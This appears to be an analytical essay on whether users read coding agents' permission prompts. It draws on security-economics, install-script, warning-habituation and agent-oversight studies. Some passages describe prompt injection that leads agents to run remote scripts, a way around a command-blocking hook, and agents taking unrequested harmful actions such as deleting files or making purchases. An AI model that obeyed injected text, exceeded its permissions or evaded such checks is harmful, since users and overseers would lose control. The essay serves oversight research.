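Security researchers had this argument long before there were coding agents. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a sound economic decision. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed a simple test. Suppose a piece of advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δ*p*, and that being a victim costs *H*. Then the advice is worth following only if:

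cost of following it < Δ*p* × *H*

Following security advice takes everyone time every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours clearing up, even advice that prevented every case would save time overall only if it took each user less than about one second a day. Herley estimated that the average user spent 2.22 minutes a year cleaning up after phishing, the use of fake websites to steal passwords. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long.

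Permission prompts do badly on the same test. Suppose a user runs one 200-call task a day, 250 days a year, and spends 15 seconds reading each of the task's 32 prompts. That takes 33 hours a year, not counting time the agent spends waiting. If a typical accident loses the user ten hours, reading the prompts is worthwhile only if it prevents more than three accidents a year. If an accident loses a hundred hours, reading has to prevent one every three years. Nobody has good figures for how often such accidents happen to individuals, but most users surely don't expect them to happen that often.

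Approving prompts without reading them comes out even worse. At five seconds a click, it takes eleven hours a year, and a user who reads nothing gets no protection in return. Bypass mode also gives no protection but saves those hours, which is Fisher's point in economic terms.

The result depends heavily on the number of prompts. One 15-second prompt a day takes about an hour a year, and it saves at least that much time if it prevents one ten-hour loss every ten years. Herley's argument is therefore a poor reason to switch off a prompt that appears only before something like deleting a home folder. He also wrote that readers should not take the paper as encouragement to ignore security advice.

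Averages can also mislead an individual. Herley pointed out that American banks refunded nearly all losses from online fraud, so a victim mostly lost time. Bank refunds cover stolen money, but they can't replace the only copy of a thesis. Someone who couldn't recover from a loss may reasonably do more to prevent it than the average loss would justify, as people do when they buy insurance. But keeping a backup would usually take less effort than reading 8,000 prompts a year, and it would also protect against accidents the user failed to spot.

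The argument has a bigger problem when accidents also harm other people. A later article, *More is Not the Answer* (Herley, 2016), explicitly states the premise that consumers both bear the burden of security measures and receive the benefit. Suppose instead that an accident takes ten hours of the user's time and 990 hours of other people's. The user still gains from reading the prompts only if doing so prevents more than three accidents a year, but everyone taken together gains if it prevents one every thirty years. Between those two rates, skipping the prompts is rational for the user but leaves people as a whole worse off.

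Agents could plausibly cause such losses. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 52% of developers worked on projects with proprietary or confidential code, 49% on projects with sensitive data and 38% on production systems, the live systems that customers use. The 65 who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving actions without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. Their teams may have other checks that catch mistakes later. But if people read more carefully when strangers had more to lose, one would expect the opposite pattern.

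Hobbyists can harm others too, even when their own computers hold nothing valuable, because criminals collect hijacked home computers into networks called botnets and use them to attack other people. A study of home users, summarized in *Maps Showing Spread of ZeroAccess Botnet*, identified eight "folk models" of viruses and hackers that people use to decide which security advice to follow. It concluded that botnets are hard to eliminate partly because their designers exploit gaps in these models, so many owners never take steps against them. An owner who thinks hackers only want rich targets sees no reason to protect a cheap laptop. An agent that installs malicious software on that laptop could do its owner little visible harm and still hurt many other people.

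Herley's original argument still holds when it includes other people's losses. He compared the cost of checking web addresses with all American phishing losses, including those the banks absorbed, and the advice still cost far more than it could save. Defending skipped prompts on the same grounds would require an equivalent total for agents, covering losses to employers, customers and strangers as well as users, and no such total exists.

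Harness makers don't have to wait for that figure before acting. Herley's later article advises designers to treat what users do as a fixed constraint and never to give an order they know people will disobey. Anthropic suspects that many Claude Code users approve prompts reflexively, and Amazon has warned that permission fatigue could lead Kiro users to miss unsafe actions. By Herley's standard, a company that knows this can't rely on users reading the prompts as its main protection, especially for people who never saw the prompt.

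## What did piping install scripts into a shell already show about developers and risk?

Programmers were running code they hadn't read long before coding agents existed, often because a reputable publisher told them to. The usual way is to copy one line from a web page into a terminal:

`curl -fsSL ADDRESS | sh`

Piping an install script into a shell downloads a file of setup commands from a web address and runs it before the user has seen any of it. Critics have attacked the practice for more than ten years, but publishers still recommend it. Skipping an AI agent's permission prompts involves a similar tradeoff, but the differences mostly make agents riskier.

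### What the line does

`curl` downloads whatever is at a web address. *Claude Code Setup* (Nakagami, 2026) explains that the letters after it make `curl` fail if the server reports an error, hide the progress display but still show errors, and follow redirects. The vertical bar, or pipe, passes the downloaded text to the shell, `sh`, which runs each command as it arrives instead of waiting for the whole script. The line saves no copy of the script.

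The script often just downloads and installs the actual program. One version of Cursor's installer, from September 2025, identifies the operating system and processor, creates a folder, then downloads and unpacks the program.

A post on the Open Source Initiative's forum names Docker, Homebrew, nvm and oh-my-zsh as big projects that have users install them by piping a script into a shell. Makers of coding agents do the same. Anthropic's *Advanced setup* recommends such a command for Claude Code on Macs and Linux, and Cursor's *Installation* gives one for its command-line agent. OpenAI offers one for Codex, as does JetBrains' *Junie CLI Installer* for Junie. Someone who follows these instructions runs unread code before the agent shows its first permission prompt.

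### The objections

The security company Paragonie (2015) listed piping install scripts into a shell among the technology industry's "incredibly dangerous habits" because users download unvalidated data and immediately run it.

Even if a developer first reads an install script in a browser, the server can send the shell a different one. `curl` normally identifies itself when it requests a file, so a malicious server can send the harmful version only to `curl`. The server can also use timing to detect that a shell is running the script as it downloads. A plain download arrives at a steady pace, but if the script begins with a two-second pause, the shell stops reading during the pause and the data backs up until the server can detect the delay. The server can then finish the script with malicious commands. *curl-bash-attack*, a working demonstration, does this by timing data packets, a method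 that a blogger published in 2016.

An interrupted download can also do damage. If a script contains `rm -rf ~/.oldtool` and the connection drops just after the slash, the shell may run `rm -rf ~/`, which deletes the user's home folder. A 2026 blog post, *The curl | sh install line is a supply-chain decision*, recommends that publishers prevent this by putting all the commands inside a function and calling it only on the script's last line, so that a script cut short does nothing.

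Piping a script into a shell also doesn't check who wrote it. A cryptographic signature would let users confirm that a file came from the holder of a particular key, even if someone else had taken over the server. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, is weaker protection because an attacker who can change the script can also change a checksum stored beside it.

The web page that shows the command is also a weak point. According to the same blog post, install pages often load marketing code from other companies, and any of it could replace the command as the user copies it, so that the pasted command differs from the one on the screen.

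### The defence

Kenton Varda's company, Sandstorm, offered its software through a command that piped an install script into a shell, and drew a lot of scorn for it. In *Is curl|bash insecure?*, Varda (2015) replied that software on Linux normally has the full authority of the user who runs it, however it was installed. Most package managers, which install software from a shared catalogue, also run scripts from the package during installation. A publisher who wanted to harm users could do so in the program as easily as in the install script.

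*What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) found install scripts in 2.2% of the packages on npm, the main catalogue for JavaScript. The researchers searched those scripts for suspicious terms such as `curl` and the names of password files, and 11 of the 74 packages they flagged were malicious.

Reading an install script may not help much. Someone who read all of Cursor's installer would learn where the program came from but almost nothing about what it does. The program itself is far longer than the script, and publishers often ship programs in a form that people can't read.

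Varda also argued that HTTPS, the encrypted connection, confirms that the server belongs to the domain in the address and stops anyone in between from altering the script. Firefox, Chrome and Rust relied on HTTPS in the same way for their main downloads. Atomic Object's *The Security Spectrum of curl* similarly calls the unencrypted version by far the most irresponsible, and the responsible version risky but probably not the worst way to get software.

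Varda accepted the objection about signing and published a way to verify Sandstorm's installer against its developers' keys, but users had to do the check themselves and get the keys from somewhere other than Sandstorm's server. Verifying Claude Code takes similar work. Anthropic signs a list of checksums for each release, but users have to import a key, compare its fingerprint, verify the signature on the list and then check the program against the list. If they install Claude Code through a Linux package manager, it checks the signature automatically. The recommended install command also sets up automatic updates, so the user is trusting every later version as well as the first.

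### Two kinds of documented harm

The best-known case involves Codecov, a company whose service measures how much of a program's code its tests run. Customers' build systems, which assemble and test software automatically, fetched Codecov's upload script and ran it. In 2021 an attacker found a storage key that Codecov had left inside a public software image and used it to change the script in Codecov's storage. The one-line change, described in Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), sent the attacker the address of the customer's code repository and every environment variable on the build machine. Build systems often keep passwords and access keys in these variables.

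*Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dates the start of the tampering to 31 January and its discovery to 1 April. The malicious version was live for 108 separate periods during those two months. HTTPS offered no protection because the altered script really did come from Codecov. Reading the script once during setup wouldn't have helped either, since the attacker changed it later.

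One customer caught the tampering by comparing the script's checksum with the one Codecov published on GitHub. Codecov admitted in *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) that customers had always been able to make this check, but that it had not properly documented how. It called piping `curl` to a shell "rife with security issues" and replaced the script with a signed program. Four weeks after the discovery, Victor Stinner of the Python project reported in *Code coverage on the CI* (2021) that Python's own build systems still ran the script without validating it.

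The other kind of harm comes from impostors. Security companies use the name ClickFix for attacks that persuade people to paste a harmful command into their own computer. ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026) reports Cato Networks' findings on Google ads for Claude Code, Codex and Homebrew. The ads ran under the names of unrelated businesses and led to fake installer pages, where the one-line command fetched malware. TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide can be used to empty crypto wallets* reports that attackers put a fake Claude Code guide on a genuine claude.ai page, through its conversation-sharing feature, and bought an ad for it. Cato Networks and Huntress, which analysed the claude.ai case, sell security services, so their reports are better evidence that these campaigns exist than of how common they are.

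These attacks undermine Varda's defence more than Codecov's accident does. The victims trusted Anthropic or OpenAI but ran a stranger's code. HTTPS correctly identified a server that belonged to the wrong people, and in the claude.ai case even the domain was right. Real publishers have also taught users that pasting a command from a web page is a normal way to install software, which probably makes the fakes easier to believe, though it's hard to say by how much.

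### Does anyone read the scripts?

Nobody seems to have measured how often developers read an install script before running it. The Codecov case isn't enough to estimate a rate, because although one customer reported the problem, others may have checked the script while the clean version was up, or not checked it at all.

The nearest recent survey to the question of install scripts is about suggested edits. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) asked people in software development about tools that suggest their next edit, which they accept by pressing Tab. From 269 usable responses out of 385, it concluded that developers often trust a suggestion because it looks plausible, without checking its security. They are probably no more careful with install scripts, since a suggested edit appears on the screen before they accept it, while they have to go out of their way to read a script. This is a guess, but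 Herley's argument about the effort that security advice demands suggests why they might reasonably not bother to read the scripts.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

Piping an install script into a shell and skipping an agent's permission prompts both save time by leaving out inspection, and both rely on trust in a company. With an install script, the user chooses one publisher on one occasion, whereas an agent issues a stream of commands that nobody chose beforehand. The user in the earlier example, who runs one 200-call task on each of 250 days, has an agent make 50,000 tool calls a year. If that person also installs 20 programs by script, the average call would have to be 2,500 times less likely to cause harm than the average install for the two habits to carry the same yearly risk. That could well be true, since many calls only read a file, but a good record with install scripts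 doesn't establish it.

Scripts also have a protection that agents' commands usually lack, because thousands of people run the same script and anyone who finds a problem can warn the rest, as Codecov's customer did. If 10,000 users run a script and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of checking it properly, the chance that at least one does so is 99.995% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Attackers can reduce those odds by showing the bad version only some of the time. But an agent usually composes a command for one project in one session. No one else will see it, and there is no published checksum to compare it with, so if the user doesn't check it, there may be no other chance to catch a problem.

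Trust in the publisher doesn't carry over well either. Someone may have good reason to trust Anthropic's software, but prompt injection lets strangers influence the commands Claude Code issues. Monperrus (2026), in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security*, gives the example of a package whose instructions recommend running an extra script "for best performance". An agent that reads them while setting up a project may run it. Monperrus also considers it a new danger that the script would run with the developer's credentials, but that was already true when developers pasted install commands themselves.

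Agents encounter many instructions to pipe a script into a shell. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, examined 48,682 skills, which are add-ons containing instructions for an agent and sometimes code. They checked by hand every match for `curl` piped to a shell in the skills' instruction files and found 445 genuine instructions to run it. More than half of those were outside the installation section. The commands run only if the model decides to issue them, so the count measures exposure rather than damage.

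Whether an agent will download and run a remote script on request depends on the product. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested seven AI applications with such requests. Cursor and Cline ran the script when explicitly told to, unless the address was obviously malicious, such as one containing attacker.com. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and two others refused. The test dates from March, and a real attacker would choose a less suspicious address.

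Claude Code's automated reviewer now blocks downloading and executing code by default, and Anthropic gives `curl | bash` as an example. Anthropic also recommends that users run a command that the reviewer would normally stop the agent from running. The difference makes some sense because the user took the address from Anthropic's documentation, while the agent could have found one anywhere. However, the reviewer lets the agent install packages that the project's files already list, and those packages can run install scripts of their own.

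Blocking the pattern also has limits. Monperrus wrote a check that intercepts Claude Code's commands before they run, and it stopped all five versions of the line he tried. But he points out that it doesn't stop an agent that saves the script to a file and then runs the file.

A decade of criticism did not stop developers piping install scripts into a shell, and the companies that make agents adopted the practice too, so warnings alone probably won't persuade people to read what their agents do. Codecov's unused checksum also suggests that even professional developers seldom use optional checks. This precedent is a poor guide to how much harm skipping permission prompts will cause, because nobody has counted how many install scripts run safely, and agents run a different mix of commands.

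Agents could improve on the old habit because they can read a long install script in seconds before running it, which few people would do. Monperrus mentions this as an advantage of saving the script to disk first. But the script's author can include text meant to influence the agent.

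## What does research on security warnings say about repeated prompts?

Repeated warnings can lose much of their effect within weeks. In one experiment, people refused 87% of risky apps at the start and 55% three weeks later. But a study of 25 million browser warnings found that some kinds stopped most people who saw them. Those warnings were nearly always right, while most agent prompts concern something harmless.

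### Habituation and deliberate choice

Habituation is why people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. According to one widely used theory, the brain forms a model of something when a person first sees it, then compares later sightings with that model. When a sighting matches the model, the response weakens without any conscious decision. The response partly recovers after a break and returns when the stimulus changes.

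A person can also ignore a warning on purpose, as in Herley's argument about the burden of security advice. Deliberate dismissal and habituation both look like a quick click on "yes", but they call for different remedies. Better evidence about the danger could change a deliberate choice, though it does much less for habituation, which can affect even someone who intends to read every prompt.

### Five days in a scanner and three weeks in an app store

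Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured attention directly, using a brain scanner that also tracked eye movements. On five consecutive days, volunteers in the scanner rated the severity of security warnings. The analysis covers 15 people. Each day they saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest appeared in four versions, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

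Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as people saw the same warning repeatedly within a session. They also looked at fewer points on each warning, an average of 9.1 on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Some attention returned overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Attention fell more slowly for warnings that changed.

The researchers acknowledged that nobody sees 160 security warnings on a normal day. Some agent users may see that many prompts, since five 200-call tasks would produce about 160 at Kiro's rate.

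The second experiment tested whether people also stop obeying warnings. Each weekday, students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had built and presented as someone else's. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had to refuse any app whose permissions included charging their credit card, deleting their photos, recording audio at any time or selling their browsing data. They had passed a quiz on these rules and been warned that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

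Of 134 students, 102 took part long enough to be included in the results. They saw an average of 4.74 permission warnings per weekday, and more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. The warning always had the same design for 55 students and kept changing design for the other 47. Both groups refused 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, students who saw the same design refused 55%, while those who saw changing designs refused 76%.

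Each warning had only a small effect. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, the odds that a student would refuse a risky app began at about eight to one and fell by roughly 2.7% with each warning when the design never changed. A student saw about 71 warnings over 15 days, which brings the odds down to 8 × 0.9734⁷¹, or about 1.2 to one. That is a 54% chance of refusing, close to the students' actual refusal rate.

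At the end, the students still rated the forbidden permissions as far more worrying than the harmless ones (6.03 against 1.97 on a seven-point scale), so ignorance doesn't explain the fall. They could also easily refuse an app, because each day's list had ten to choose from.

However, nothing bad happened to the students who broke the rule, so they may have learned that the warnings were safe to ignore. This was true of both groups, so it can't easily explain the 21-point gap between them, but it may have contributed to the fall in each. Agent users are in a similar position, since approving a command without reading it usually does no harm.

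### Ordinary notifications wear out warnings too

People can be habituated to a warning they have never seen if it looks like something they often dismiss. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, participants had to dismiss a small notification about their score. Some saw a security warning after the first picture, before any notification, and others saw it after 14 notifications.

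One warning, a website's request for the user's location, closely resembled the notification. About 25% of participants accepted it when it came first, and about 46% accepted it after the 14 notifications. Acceptance of a similar-looking request to install a browser extension rose from about 25% to 39%, although the statistical evidence for that rise was weaker. Acceptance did not clearly change for two warnings that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet that contained code.

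To check whether people were just tired, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead. These participants dismissed it no faster after 14 notifications than at the start, which suggests that tiredness wasn't the cause. The warnings differed in what they asked as well as in how they looked, so similarity may not be the whole explanation. A later article by the same team, also called *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment on the same effect. It concludes that the effect can occur even when people can consciously tell a warning from a notification, and that making warnings look different or require a different response reduces it.

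Agent prompts can look identical even when the user is approving different code, as in the failing-test example. Varying the text might not help, because the group whose refusals fell most in Vance's app store study also saw permissions that varied from app to app.

### Browser warnings that most people obey

In early laboratory studies, between about half and all of the participants clicked past browser warnings, which suggested that the warnings were nearly useless. But in one of these studies, more than 40% said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

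In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined how people responded to 25.4 million Firefox and Chrome warnings on their own computers. The data came from people who shared usage statistics with the browsers' makers. Malware warnings concern sites that distribute harmful software, and certificate warnings appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity.

| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
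|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

False alarms are probably one reason for the difference between the rows. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list with very few errors, so users who turned back were nearly always right to do so. Certificate warnings often result from a site owner's mistake. Earlier research found that 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered one for this reason.

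Firefox and Chrome also counted repeat visits differently. Firefox normally remembered a user's decision to trust a site's certificate, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one site when warned but continues to another on nine visits. Firefox would record one continuation out of two warnings (50%), and Chrome nine out of ten (90%), for the same behaviour. Chrome also gave users no way past certificate errors on some important sites, such as PayPal. Its figures therefore left out some of the warnings people were most likely to obey, which Akhawe and Felt estimate could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

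The timing data fit the idea that repetition dulls attention. The most common certificate error made up 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings. Users continued past it 82% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18% of the warnings. Users continued past them 57% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds. Users may have had good reasons to treat the two errors differently, so this evidence is only suggestive.

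Technical skill didn't reliably protect people. In Firefox, 34.8% of Linux users continued past phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% of Windows users, although Linux offers no extra defence against a fake website. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, and Akhawe and Felt only assumed that Linux users were more skilled. Still, the Firefox result is a reason not to expect programmers to read prompts more carefully than other people.

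In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) showed Chrome users a copy of Firefox's certificate warning to separate the effect of design from differences between the browsers' users. Across 130,754 warnings of seven designs, users continued past 67.9% of the standard Chrome warnings and 56.1% of the copies. The researchers estimated that design, including an extra confirmation box that Firefox used and the copy lacked, explained between a third and a half of the gap between the browsers.

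Several popular ideas made almost no difference, including adding a picture of a policeman and removing the human figure from the Firefox design. The copy of the Firefox design required two clicks to continue, but 98% of people who made the first click also made the second. Firefox's own confirmation box, which gave technical details, turned back about 15% of those who reached it. A bare "are you sure?" seems to add very little, because most people have already decided.

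### Android and Windows

In 2011, Android phones listed the permissions an app wanted on the last screen before installation. About 90% of apps showed a permission warning. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 others installing apps. In each group, 17% looked at the permissions. Of the people observed, 42% didn't know the list existed. Three others volunteered that they used to read it but had stopped, and one said she had gradually stopped worrying about location access because so many apps asked for it.

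Most people who did read the list would have struggled to use it. Only 3% of the survey respondents answered three questions about permissions correctly. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as chose the right answer.

A fifth of the observed group were aware of permissions and understood them reasonably well. The researchers suggested that this minority could protect other users through app reviews, and some participants had learned about suspicious permissions that way. As with install scripts, though, this shared checking can't cover a command that an agent writes for one user.

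Windows Vista's User Account Control prompts were closer to those of coding agents. They asked for approval whenever a program tried to change the system. In *User Account Control*, a post by the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of Windows, Fathi (2008) reported that home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of the prompts, and 91% after an update. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could say in any detail why a prompt had appeared. Fathi wrote that some expert users had turned the feature off and that Microsoft was concerned people were responding out of habit.

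Microsoft had already reduced the number of prompts, and the share of sessions with at least one fell from half in the first months to a third. The approval rate didn't fall with it, but as with Claude Code, that rate alone can't show whether people read less. Participants understood the new dialogs Microsoft was testing for Windows 7 much better, and 83% could explain why the dialogs had appeared. However, it is easier to explain a prompt during a test than to read one at home after seeing hundreds of others.

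User Account Control also changed software, whether or not users read its prompts. The prompts annoyed customers, which gave software makers an incentive to avoid triggering them, and the number of programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149.

### Rare dangers and reliable machines

Besides habituation to the prompt itself, two other mechanisms can make people miss dangers even when they are looking for them. The first, which psychologists call the prevalence effect, is that people miss rare targets more often than common ones. In an experiment published in 2005 by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools, somewhat as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

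People who rarely find what they are searching for probably miss it more often because they become quicker to conclude that nothing is there. In a later study, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let searchers correct their last answer, and the effect largely disappeared. Many of the misses may therefore have been hasty responses rather than failures to see the target. Agent users often can't correct a hasty approval, because the command runs at once.

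Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested it in 1993 with a simulated flying task. Volunteers steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82% when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures.

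This matters for users who answer an agent's prompts while doing something else. Their attention may drop because the agent has been working well, and a better-designed prompt might not fix that. The experiment also suggests that undivided attention helps a lot, but a user who gives an agent undivided attention loses much of the benefit of using it.

### Doctors and drug alerts

Hospitals have dealt with similar prompts for decades. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and unsuitable doses. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

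Many of those decisions were sensible. In a 2014 study of American outpatient clinics, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode about half of the alerts, and that about half of the overrides they reviewed were appropriate. That share varied by type of alert, which an overall override rate does not show. About nine in ten overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, but only about one in eight overrides of advice about patients with poor kidney function were.

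Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that primary-care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Acceptance also fell when a larger share of the reminders were repeats. But the researchers found no sign that clinicians grew numb to a newly introduced alert over time. The number of alerts a person receives at once may therefore matter more than how long they have used the system, which is a reason for caution about extending the app-store curve to long-term users of agents.

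### Which findings apply to agent prompts?

Agent prompts meet most of the conditions in which warnings fail. They are frequent, look alike, interrupt a task the user wants finished, and nearly all concern harmless actions. The students in the app store had more practice at refusing than most agent users get, because over a third of their warnings called for it. If one agent request in a thousand is dangerous, the prevalence effect should make that request harder to spot. Certificate warnings are therefore a closer comparison than malware warnings.

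Allow rules resemble Firefox's remembered exceptions and should make the remaining prompts easier to notice. But a Firefox exception covered one certificate on one site, whereas a rule allowing Python covers any Python program the agent might write.

Agent prompts also differ from security warnings in ways that probably make them less effective. A malware warning identifies a problem and recommends leaving. A permission prompt usually shows only the action the agent is about to take, and the user must work out whether it is dangerous. Leaving a suspicious website means missing one page, while refusing an agent's command can halt the whole task. Warning research mostly tests whether people notice and obey a message that contains the relevant facts, and a prompt to run `npm test` doesn't contain them.

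Other differences favour the agent user. People who install apps often don't know what a permission means, but a programmer can understand many shell commands at a glance. Agent prompts also give information that many Windows prompts lacked. One Vista user complained about being asked "if I want to do what I just told the computer to do". An agent user might ask for a test to be repaired and leave the model to choose the commands, so the prompt may be the first chance to learn that one of them would delete a folder.

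## How often does a person at the prompt stop a harmful action?

In the largest experiment so far, paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command about one time in seven. In a much smaller study, people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant running everyday errands and refused about six in ten unrequested actions. The rates differ partly because the prompts looked different and partly because people were doing different things when the prompts appeared. Neither study observed people using their own agents on their own files.

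### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

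The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. According to Anthropic, the reviewer alone stopped 800 commands and the tester alone stopped 6, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
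| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person check the commands the reviewer allowed would have stopped only six more, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. Those commands were probably harder for people to recognise as harmful too. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the experiment used, and if there were only a few, one or two could have produced this pattern.

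Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but points out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 17% for the reviewer's miss rate on real traffic.

### The decline within a session

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. If an agent prompted as often as Kiro, a user would pass 50 prompts during the second 200-call task of the day. Most testers must have seen their dangerous command fairly early, since the overall average of 13.6% is much closer to 17% than to 5%. Someone who works with an agent all day may therefore block a smaller share than the average.

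Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all prompts. After 50 prompts, testers were refusing dangerous commands only slightly more often than that.

The fall is close to what habituation would predict, based on the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, in which the odds of refusing a risky app fell by about 2.7% with each warning. A 17% chance of refusing is odds of about 0.205 to one. After 50 prompts, the odds would be 0.205 × 0.9734⁵⁰, or about 0.053 to one, which is a 5% chance. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the students saw 50 warnings over about two weeks and the testers saw them in one session.

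Differences between testers could also explain the figures, because each tester met only one dangerous command and the figures don't track anyone getting worse. The comparison is fair if the research company chose at random when each tester met the command, but Anthropic doesn't describe how the company chose. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were mostly fast clickers, they may have been less careful from the start.

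### How much weight the 13.6% can bear

With 1,053 people, chance alone would move the result by only about two percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is whether people behave the same way on their own computers as they did in the study.

The testers had nothing to lose, which was also a weakness of laboratory studies of browser warnings. People were much more careful with those warnings when researchers observed them using their own computers. A developer who sees a command that would delete their own work might well refuse it more often than 13.6% of the time.

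Other features of the experiment probably made the testers look better than real users. They knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, while a real agent's mistakes can look like routine work. Each session also contained a dangerous command, which is probably far more often than most users see one. It's hard to say whether these effects outweigh the ones in the opposite direction, so 13.6% could be too low or too high for real users.

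Anthropic describes the testers as "paid professional testers" in its text but as "paid developers" in a chart caption. The difference matters because many professional testers know little about shell commands and might not recognise a dangerous one even if they read it. Developers would be more likely to recognise it.

The experiment also has no refusal rate for harmless commands. Someone who refused 13.6% of commands without reading them would get the same score as someone who read the prompts and noticed danger 13.6% of the time. Likewise, a reviewer that blocked nearly every command, harmless or not, would score well.

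Finally, Anthropic paid for the experiment and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It hasn't published the commands, and the test would favour its reviewer if it picked them from the categories the reviewer is designed to block. But the reviewer stopped 800 commands that the testers didn't, and the testers stopped only 6 that the reviewer didn't. The selection would have to be extremely skewed for a fairer one to reverse that result. The finding that the reviewer stopped more commands than the testers is therefore more reliable than either percentage.

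In real use, manual approval doesn't always prevent serious harm that the user didn't request. Anthropic graded sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Flagged sessions aren't typical, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

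### Eighteen errands in plain language

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 American adults who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, such as tidying an inbox, booking a ride to the airport and sending a calendar invitation. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach:

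- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- buying a $25 airport lounge pass
- reading private messages

Ting Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

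| Permission design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 of 238 (59.6%) |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 166 of 308 (53.9%) |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 97 of 245 (39.6%) |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

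The 53.9% reflects only people's decisions, because Yan's reviewer passed all seven overreach actions to the person. Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, it blocked none itself. It only removed eight harmless prompts, which didn't make people any better at catching the overreach actions.

Standing rules did badly mainly because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision for later. They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The "ask" rules prompted people about 199 overreach actions, and people approved 133. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules, for a total of 148.

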